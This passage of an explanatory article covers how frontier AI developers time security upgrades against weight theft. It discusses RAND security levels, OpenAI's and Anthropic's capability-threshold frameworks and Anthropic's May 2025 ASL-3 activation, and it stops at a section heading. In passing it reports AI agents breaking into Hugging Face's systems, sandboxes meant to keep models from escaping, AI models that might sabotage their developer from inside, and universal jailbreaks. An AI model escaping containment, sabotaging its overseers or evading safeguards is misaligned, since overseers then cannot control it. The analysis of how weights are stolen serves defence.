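# When should frontier AI developers strengthen security: at capability thresholds or by fixed dates?

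## What are the two ways to decide when AI developers strengthen security?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models. As those models improve at hacking or biology, they become more attractive to thieves, and several developers have published promises to tighten their security in response. A developer can either wait to upgrade until a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, or pick a date and have the stronger protection working by then, whatever its models can do.

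The choice between capability thresholds and fixed dates matters because security takes time to put in place, and it has to work before a model is worth stealing. Nobody knows in advance when that will be. A developer that strengthens security too late may permanently lose control of the model, while acting too early means paying for guards and special hardware, and slowing research, before it is necessary.

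### What a thief would take

Developers mainly need to protect a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, but a computer can copy them like any other data. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's restrictions.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why model weights are such a good target for theft. Someone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated at the time that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

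A developer cannot undo the theft of a model, because the thief can make more copies at will and the developer cannot control who uses them or for what. The developer may not even notice the theft, since it still has its own copy and, according to RAND, most advanced attackers stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, added that a thief can remove the safety training that a developer gave the model before release.

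Misuse through a product is a different problem from theft. Most people reach a frontier model through a website or an API, a connection over which other software sends it requests, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. If a customer asks for help with a cyberattack, the developer can log the request, refuse it, close the account and improve its filters. It can do none of this once somebody else runs the model on their own machines. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, also notes that running a model locally limits the monitoring of misuse, compared with access only through an API or a website. RAND therefore set aside misuse of legitimate APIs. The two problems overlap when someone collects enough answers through the product to train an imitation of the model, which RAND counts among the routes to theft.

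### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

How strong the protection must be depends on who is trying to break it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), according to the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions in full. Condensed, with one control picked out for each level, they look like this:

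| Level | Typical attacker | Resources behind one operation | One of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A hobbyist hacker (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login: a password plus a further proof of identity |
| SL2 | A professional hacker working alone (OC2) | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | A criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee (OC3) | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an employee has far less money but starts out inside | At least two people approve every change to sensitive code |
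| SL4 | A state-sponsored group on a routine operation (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources built up over decades | Outside production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

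Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it, and the table shows one control out of dozens. To draw up the full lists, RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and had experts rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against.

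To illustrate a limit on outgoing data, RAND gives the example of a server that can send no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a thief with full use of the connection would need some 285 years to extract a one-terabyte model. Thieves may not need every digit of every number in the model, and RAND advises assuming that a tenth of the file or less would be enough. Extracting a tenth would still take more than 28 years. Software can enforce the limit at SL3, but hardware must enforce it at SL4, where RAND no longer trusts software at the critical points because a state's hackers may know of flaws that nobody else has found.

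Most of the argument about timing concerns SL4 and SL5. Up to SL3, a company can get a long way by strictly applying good commercial practice. Above SL3, it faces attackers who can intercept communications and are legally protected in their own countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. The controls needed at these levels begin to change how data centres are built and how researchers work, and some may take years to put in place. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

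The upper levels are also the least settled. RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5: some thought the SL3 controls would already hold off every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore offers its lists as a tool for calibration and warns against treating them as a standard. Attackers' capabilities have also changed since RAND wrote them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive hacking much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. Because RAND defines its attacker classes by number of people and budget, the attacker in the first row, one person with $1,000, can probably do more damage now than RAND's description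 suggested.

The scale is still in use. RAND reused it in July 2026 for a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on protecting research know-how, and sought comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft technical standard, takes the name SL5 and the threat it addresses from RAND. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though according to its acknowledgments, contributing does not mean endorsing. People also use the levels to describe how secure companies are. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, since the companies do not publish this information.

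RAND did not say which model needs which level, or by when. Thresholds and dates are two ways of filling in that blank.

### Thresholds, dates and the time between

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in a model, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer's framework requires stronger protection. A capability-triggered upgrade is a security improvement that a developer must make when a model reaches the threshold, or when the developer cannot show that the model is below it. Tests of dangerous abilities often give ambiguous results, and Anthropic upgraded its security in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold. Anthropic published its first framework of this type in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December.

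Calendar-driven hardening means improving security by a fixed date, regardless of what the models can do by then. A developer might promise to reach SL4 by the end of a given year and keep to that even if its newest model was less capable than expected. Proposals to start on state-proof security immediately are close to this approach. For instance, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach the top of RAND's scale in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

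An invented developer, Dunmore, makes the difference easier to see. Dunmore has a capability threshold and no dates. Its story runs as follows:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2031 | A Dunmore model first has the ability that the threshold describes. Nobody at the company knows it yet. |
| 1 April 2031 | Dunmore finishes its tests, declares the threshold reached and decides to upgrade. |
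| 1 September 2031 | A well-equipped foreign intelligence service is ready to go after the model. From here on the model needs the stronger security. |
| 1 April 2032 | The new controls work. |

The **detection delay** is the time between a model gaining a capability and its developer declaring the threshold reached, here the three months from January to April. The **lead time** runs from the decision to upgrade until the new controls work, which takes Dunmore twelve months. The **warning time** runs from when the model first has the capability that should trigger the upgrade to when it needs stronger security. Dunmore has eight months of warning time, but three pass before it knows the model has the capability. The **exposure gap** is the period in which a model needs stronger security than it has, which for Dunmore is the seven months from September 2031 to April 2032.

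If the developer decides on the same day that it declares, the sum is simple:

exposure gap = detection delay + lead time − warning time

For Dunmore, the gap is 3 + 12 − 8 = 7 months. If the result is zero or less, there is no gap. Any delay between declaring and deciding adds to the total.

Dunmore can reduce the first two numbers by testing more often or by doing some of the building work before the trigger fires. The warning time is harder to influence. It depends partly on the threshold, which gives more warning if Dunmore set it well below the dangerous ability and may give none if Dunmore set it right at that ability. It also depends on how fast the models improve and on what thieves are planning, and Dunmore can see little of the thieves' plans. In practice, nobody could have filled in the third row of the table in advance.

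If Dunmore had instead announced in 2029 that the new controls would work by 1 July 2031, and had met that date, they would have been ready two months before the model needed them, leaving no exposure gap. But the date was a guess about when dangerous models would arrive. If the same model had come a year earlier, it would have needed the stronger security from September 2030, and Dunmore would have left it exposed for ten months by sticking to its schedule. If it had come two years later, the controls would have been in place for 26 months before anyone needed them, inconveniencing researchers all that time.

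The threshold version gives the same seven-month gap in all of these cases, as long as the three intervals stay the same. Its result depends on whether the warning period is long enough for the testing and the building, not on a forecast of the year the capability arrives. The result of a fixed date does depend on that forecast, but a slow test doesn't affect it.

A third pattern, which no one recommends but which is familiar from the rest of computer security, is to upgrade after an incident. In 2008, malware known as Agent.btz infected the US Department of Defense. According to RAND, it came from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East, and the episode led to the creation of US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks. When the break-in is the trigger, the lead time starts only after the exposure gap has opened. An army can clean its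 computers and carry on, but a developer that upgrades after a model's weights are stolen protects its later models and not the one the thief already has.

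## What do developers' frameworks require when a model crosses a threshold?

A developer that adopts a capability threshold makes an if-then commitment that if a model can do some stated dangerous thing, then the developer must have certain protections. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed such company policies under the name "responsible scaling policies". In the post announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) gave the example that if a model's skill in biology could help somebody make a weapon, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed Anthropic's first policy, and Google DeepMind also adopted what Anthropic calls a broadly similar framework.

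Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, planning to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

### Why developers made the promise conditional

Under a conditional promise, a developer has to strengthen security only once it has something dangerous to protect. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and the company wanted a way to handle risks that did not exist yet but might arrive quickly. Protecting a 2023 chatbot from foreign intelligence services would have slowed research for little benefit.

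People can also agree on conditions more easily than on dates. Suppose one manager expects models that can help build biological weapons within two years, and another doubts they will come within twenty. They will struggle to agree on next year's security budget, but both can accept a rule that applies only if such a model is developed, since the sceptic doesn't expect to pay for more security soon.

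Anthropic wanted the policy to put pressure on its own staff too. It made safeguards a requirement for training and launching new models, so everyone who wanted to ship a model had a reason to care about safeguards, and it reports that this worked. It had also hoped to use each threshold to show other companies and governments its evidence and persuade them to act, but this mostly failed because test results were rarely clear.

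The two managers agree on when the controls must work, but their rule doesn't set when to start building them. If the controls take three years to build, the manager who expects the danger in two will want to start today and the sceptic won't, so they will be arguing about timelines again.

### How OpenAI decides that a model has crossed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, describes the route from test to decision in detail. It covers three areas in which OpenAI thinks a model could cause severe harm, by which it means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while one with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger without precedent. In condensed form, the thresholds are:

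| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, produces a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal |
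| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI may not recognise fully automated research, the threshold in the last cell, until well after a model reaches it. The company gives two ways to recognise it. One is a superhuman research agent, which testers could in principle spot early. The other is a leap like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (perhaps four weeks), at a pace the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and anyone who relies on it will learn that the model has crossed the threshold only after months of very fast progress.

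Testing begins with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, run it at its most capable settings and give it the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. It can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts, for more certainty.

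The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive, but it only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the decision, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

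This procedure usually happens late, which is a problem for preventing theft. OpenAI tests models before deployment, which includes both release to customers and internal use of any agent substantially more capable than earlier ones. By then the weights have already existed for some time. OpenAI also commits to testing a checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through development, if it forecasts that the unfinished model could pose a severe risk. How early it detects such a risk therefore depends partly on how good its forecasts are.

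Even good tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. In such cases both companies have leaned towards caution. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. It applied the same rule to its model Astra in August 2026, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This shortens the detection delay, because the developer no longer waits for proof, but it also means the developer will sometimes upgrade security for a model that never had the dangerous ability.

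### What security the threshold calls for

OpenAI lists the security practices for High models in an appendix to the Preparedness Framework. Employees get access only to what their jobs require and log in with multifactor authentication. Several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure, on-call staff watch the logs around the clock, and outside auditors regularly check the controls. OpenAI also promises several layers of defence, from the data centre's physical security to encryption, in case an intruder gets past one of them.

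OpenAI does not tie this list to any of RAND's levels, and it describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". Approval by several people resembles one of RAND's SL3 controls, but the appendix contains nothing like the hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND calls for at SL4. An outsider can't tell from the text alone whether a company that followed every item would stop a criminal gang, let alone an intelligence service. AI Lab Watch made a similar complaint about the sections on safeguards in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It found version 2 clearly better than the first, but objected that the document is a weak commitment because OpenAI generally doesn't state how much assurance its safeguards must provide.

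Anthropic gave more detail about its methods in the ASL-3 plans it published in October 2024, which are still displayed on its page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). No employee was to keep permanent, high-level access to model weights. Anyone who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would expire. Staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for surveillance devices. It called these descriptions non-binding and said it already had many of the measures in place.

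Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 is not meant to stop. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new version excludes all state-compromised insiders, and sophisticated insiders in general. RAND, by contrast, says SL3 should stop attackers such as a disgruntled employee. How far the two standards differ depends on who counts as sophisticated.

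Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect that same month. Whether or not the change was justified, it shows a weakness of voluntary thresholds, since the developer can still rewrite the standard shortly before having to meet it.

### What must stop if the security is missing

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Safeguards against misuse must be ready before release, while "appropriate security controls" must be in place during development. But OpenAI normally tests a model before deployment, so it could discover a few weeks before a launch that the model on its servers should have had High security all along.

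When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this requires only that OpenAI specify the controls, but they probably must also work, because the framework elsewhere requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

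Delaying release or halting development does little to protect weights that already exist. If OpenAI's filters against misuse aren't ready, it can delay the release, which costs money but prevents customers from misusing the model in the meantime. A thief, however, can copy the weights from the developer's own servers before release. Halting development keeps the model from becoming a more valuable target, but the exposure gap stays open for as long as the weights have too little protection. To close it without the new controls, a developer would have to take the weights offline or delete them.

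This is a reason to judge thresholds separately for misuse and for theft. The developer controls when the risk of misuse begins because it chooses the release date, so it can delay the launch until the lead time has passed. The risk of theft begins once the model is worth stealing, so a long lead time leaves the model exposed.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened before making any change, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less when the same abilities are available elsewhere. For weight security, this would matter most if a comparable model were already outside its developer's control.

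### The safety margins in Anthropic's early policy

A developer can make up for slow security upgrades by giving itself early warning. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models at least every three months. The tests were meant to trigger while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) to become dangerous.

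How much time that buys depends on how fast a developer scales up. If its effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the buffer lasts

12 × log 6 / log *g* months.

A developer that grows tenfold a year has a buffer of a little over nine months, and one that grows fourfold has more than fifteen. Some of this buffer can be lost between tests, because if a model just misses the alarm score on one test, the developer will not find out that it has passed it until the next. At tenfold growth, testing every three months leaves at least six months to complete the upgrade, while testing every six months may leave only about three.

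These figures assume that testers can measure a sixfold buffer, which Anthropic found it could not do with confidence. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic said that in one area it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer, because existing techniques could not give reliable predictions. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need proper predictions later.

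The review also found that Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Tests without these methods can underestimate a model, so the developer may learn too late that it has crossed a threshold, though Anthropic thought a serious underestimate unlikely.

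Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush. A careful test every six months may catch an ability that a hasty one would miss. But the change also doubled the longest possible wait between tests, just after Anthropic had admitted that it could not reliably measure the buffer meant to cover that wait.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties tests to new models and new uses rather than to a fixed interval. Its governance framework mentions "appropriate safety margins", such as treating a model as over the threshold when OpenAI cannot rule that out. This rule helps with uncertain test results but, unlike a sixfold buffer, doesn't set aside any particular amount of time for building safeguards.

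### When must preparation begin?

Under its framework, OpenAI will start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before it formally decides that the model has crossed it. OpenAI cites biology as an example. In June 2025, as its models approached the High capability threshold, it described the steps it was taking to strengthen safeguards and add security controls. The clause helps, but OpenAI decides for itself what counts as likely and sets no minimum period, so it could start two years or two weeks ahead and still meet the commitment.

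The framework's section on self-improvement goes a little further. OpenAI says there that reaching Critical will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and that it must have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. The lower threshold serves as an early deadline for the higher one. This is a sensible way to handle long lead times, provided enough time passes between High and Critical.

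Anthropic, for its part, published its plans for ASL-3 seven months before it first put the level into force. The main differences between the two companies' texts are as follows:

| | Anthropic, up to version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | Biological skills that could help somebody make a weapon | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat (High) |
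| Security demanded | ASL-3 Security Standard; higher levels largely undefined | A list of practices at High; not yet specified at Critical |
| Attackers to be stopped | Most attackers, but not the most capable states, sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders | "External and internal adversaries", with no RAND level |
| When it binds | At launch and during training | Security during development; protection against misuse before release |
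| Safety margin | Tests every three months, later every six; a sixfold buffer in version 1 | A model counts as over the threshold if OpenAI cannot rule it out |
| Start of preparation | Non-binding plans published in October 2024 | When a model "appears likely to cross" |

Both companies left the security for their most dangerous models unspecified. These models would most need protection against states, and RAND expects some of the necessary controls to take years to build. It is hard to start that work early when the frameworks don't specify the controls. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework, from March 2025, partly filled this gap. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and gave more detail on the safeguards for models that automate AI research. But when Anthropic replaced these rules with version 3 in February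 2026, it still described its higher levels as largely undefined.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was possibly at that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the model had reached Critical and still linked to the April 2025 framework (version 2). No replacement seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026, so version 2 remains in force.

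The governance framework quoted above is separate from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and stated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document's higher risk tiers for cyberattacks and biology largely repeat the older one's definitions of High and Critical. But its security measures for unreleased weights, such as encryption, approval by several people and restricted outgoing connections, are a permanent minimum and do not depend on a risk tier or a date.

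Since August, OpenAI has been announcing new rules in separate posts. It now requires its strictest security for work involving Astra and all other cyber-related work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The paper added that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before release to the public.

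These rules move the checks earlier, which should help against theft as well as misuse. However, OpenAI designed most of them mainly to keep its models from escaping, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A training cluster without internet access is harder to escape from and also harder to steal from, but a sandbox built to contain a model will not stop an employee who has permission to handle the weights from stealing them.

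OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that developers across the industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of shared capability thresholds, as described in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. This could help with timing, because a developer can track perplexity throughout training without waiting for a laboratory study.

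OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The company has also not specified who would enforce the thresholds.

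## How did Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade of May 2025 go?

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. Until then it had run all its models under ASL-2, whose security measures defend against opportunistic attempts to steal the weights. The upgrade was an early test of whether a promise tied to a capability threshold would lead to real security work.

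| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Published the first version of its policy, which defined ASL-3 |
| 15 October 2024 | Rewrote the ASL-3 requirements and clarified which attackers they cover |
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 22 May 2025 | Activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 |

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard about 20 months after defining it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, an October 2024 rewrite replaced detailed operational and technical measures with overall aims, so that the company could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. The standard Anthropic met in 2025 was therefore worded more loosely than the one it announced in 2023, and it gave the company more room to judge its own work.

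### Why Anthropic did not wait for proof

A model reaches the threshold that mattered for Opus 4 if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To judge this, Anthropic compares what these people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve using the online resources available in 2023. It assumes they have money and up to a year, but no special expertise at the start.

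Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, was far enough below the threshold to stay under ASL-2, though it had improved on some test tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to give its next top model ASL-3 protection, even if it had not yet established that the model needed it. Anthropic wanted to have the controls ready before they might be required and to start finding their faults.

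Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold. Anthropic was still testing whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold when it released the model, and said it might return to ASL-2 if Opus 4 had not. It did rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4.

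Anthropic called the activation precautionary, but under its own policy it had little choice once it could not show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold. The precaution was its earlier decision to prepare the controls before the test results came in. A company that read the same policy more narrowly could have waited for Opus 4's results before it started building the controls.

If the controls had not been ready, Version 2.2 would have allowed Anthropic to use a faster substitute that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network with no other purpose. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic had promised to delete the weights. It would also have had to pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

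As far as Anthropic has disclosed, it needed none of this, because the controls were working when Opus 4 launched on 22 May. But the weights existed before then, and the policy applied to storing a model as well as releasing it. Anthropic did not publish when each control began to work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weights were stored without the required controls in the weeks before launch.

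### How the main controls work

Anthropic added more than a hundred security controls for ASL-3. It chose them by considering how a thief might steal the weights: hacking employee devices, tampering with suppliers' software, breaking in, coercing people, attacking cloud servers, extending a user's existing access, and moving the data out of the company.

By May 2025 Anthropic had built a system that automatically enforced two-party authorisation, as it had planned in October 2024. Access to the model weights requires a security key and a colleague's approval, which protects the weights from someone who has taken over a single account. Permissions expire, so few accounts can reach the weights at any moment and security staff have less to watch. The control still depends on the colleague reading the request and refusing it if something looks wrong.

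Anthropic uses software allowlisting on employees' computers, so they run only programs that the company has approved. If an employee opens an infected attachment, the malware does not start because it is not an approved program. Anthropic claims only that this control, together with its detection software, blocks less sophisticated malware. An attacker who takes over an approved program, such as a web browser, may still get in.

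A thief who cannot access the model weights directly might try to change the code around them so that the company's own systems send out a copy. Change management is meant to prevent this. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to sensitive code, assigns the most critical parts to particular teams, and makes programmers sign their changes cryptographically to show who submitted them. Because extra reviews slow programmers down, it also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. This defence therefore depends partly on how well Claude notices malicious changes disguised as routine ones.

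The least conventional control is a limit on outbound bandwidth, which RAND illustrated with a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour. Anthropic has not published its file sizes or its limits, so all the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose that the weights take up 2 terabytes, an unrestricted connection carries 1.25 gigabytes per second, and the company caps all outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes per second. A thief who used the whole cap would crowd out ordinary traffic and attract attention, so a careful one might use only a tenth of it. The table also includes a thief who needs only a tenth of the file, as RAND advises defenders to assume.

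| Assumed transfer speed | Whole file (2 terabytes) | A tenth of the file (200 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit: 1.25 gigabytes per second | 27 minutes | under 3 minutes |
| The whole cap: 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| A tenth of the cap: 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days |

Whether the cap is low enough depends on how quickly the company notices a theft. If its security team needs a week to spot the slow transfer, the team will stop a thief who needs the whole file but not one who needs only a tenth of it. The company could lower the cap further, but not to zero, because the system has to send answers to customers. The calculation also assumes that all data leaves through a connection the company measures, so it does not apply to somebody who carries a storage drive out of the building.

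Anthropic described its May 2025 limits on data leaving its systems as preliminary. It expected that "over time" a thief who had deeply penetrated those systems would find it very difficult to extract the weights before being noticed, which implies that this was not yet the case. The work had already been useful in another way, since Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving before it could restrict the flow. It regards the limits as a step towards possibly moving the weights to networks with no outside connection.

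Anthropic points out that most of these measures, apart from the bandwidth limits, follow what other security-conscious companies already do. The company had 5.2% of its employees in security and related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% it had expected the standard to require. It did not have to redesign chips, build an isolated data centre or ask an intelligence agency for help. The trigger worked for an upgrade that a company could carry out largely on its own, so its success is only weak evidence that a trigger would work for SL4 or SL5.

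Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so the controls did not fully apply everywhere on the day of activation. It did not say how many exceptions and bypasses there were, or whether any of them affected access to the weights.

### Which attackers the standard covered

Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy then named the attackers. In the version of 14 May 2025, they fall into these groups:

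| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Groups outside government | Politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| States | Broad attacks that do not single out Anthropic | Operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, for instance through new methods of attack or a recruited employee |
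| Insiders | People without access to the systems that process the weights | People who have such access or can request it, and anyone a state has compromised |

Anthropic left the strongest attackers out of the ASL-3 security standard because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This makes sense if the main worry is what the thief itself will do with a weapon, because a state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model whose danger lies in helping beginners. But a state may want a frontier model for other purposes, such as catching up in AI, and could then pass the weights on.

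### What changed eight days before activation

The last row of the table reflects the 14 May revision, which extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not they work for a state.

The policy defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. An inexperienced engineer who can request temporary access to a server running Claude qualifies. Anthropic still had to defend against basic insiders, who have no such access, even if one was a brilliant hacker in the accounts department. How much the change mattered therefore depends on how many people could get access, a number Anthropic did not publish.

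Anthropic called the change a minor revision, and it consisted of little more than an amended footnote. In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the relevant danger from weapons-capable models comes from many people using them without safeguards. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. A universal jailbreak is a way of wording requests that reliably gets past a model's protections. Anthropic's argument was that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights would hardly change the overall risk.

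ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic argued that the main danger from such a model was that it might sabotage the company from inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

This argument is fairly good for weapons. A small terrorist group will probably find it easier to try thousands of prompts than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. The argument is weaker if someone steals the model for commercial reasons and copies spread, because the same terrorists could eventually run it without any protections. It seems weaker still for AI research, since a rival laboratory would have an obvious reason to steal a model that can do researchers' work, and might use it less carefully than Anthropic.

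The exclusion may also weaken protection against attackers who are still in scope. In the LessWrong discussion described below, one participant quoted the objection that criminal hackers typically break into a company by hacking an employee and using their access. If many technical employees count as sophisticated insiders, a company poorly protected against them may also be poorly protected against a criminal gang. Two-party authorisation reduces this problem because the gang would have to deceive or hack a second person.

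Within days of the activation, critics objected that Anthropic had lowered the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that already met the old standard had little reason to change it a week before a launch. If the controls met only the revised standard, Anthropic may have been violating its policy from the time it concluded that it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold until it revised the footnote.

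There are also innocent explanations. Anthropic may have met the old standard for a while with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or it may have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May. The changelog gives reasons for the change but doesn't explain its timing.

### The dispute over cloud providers

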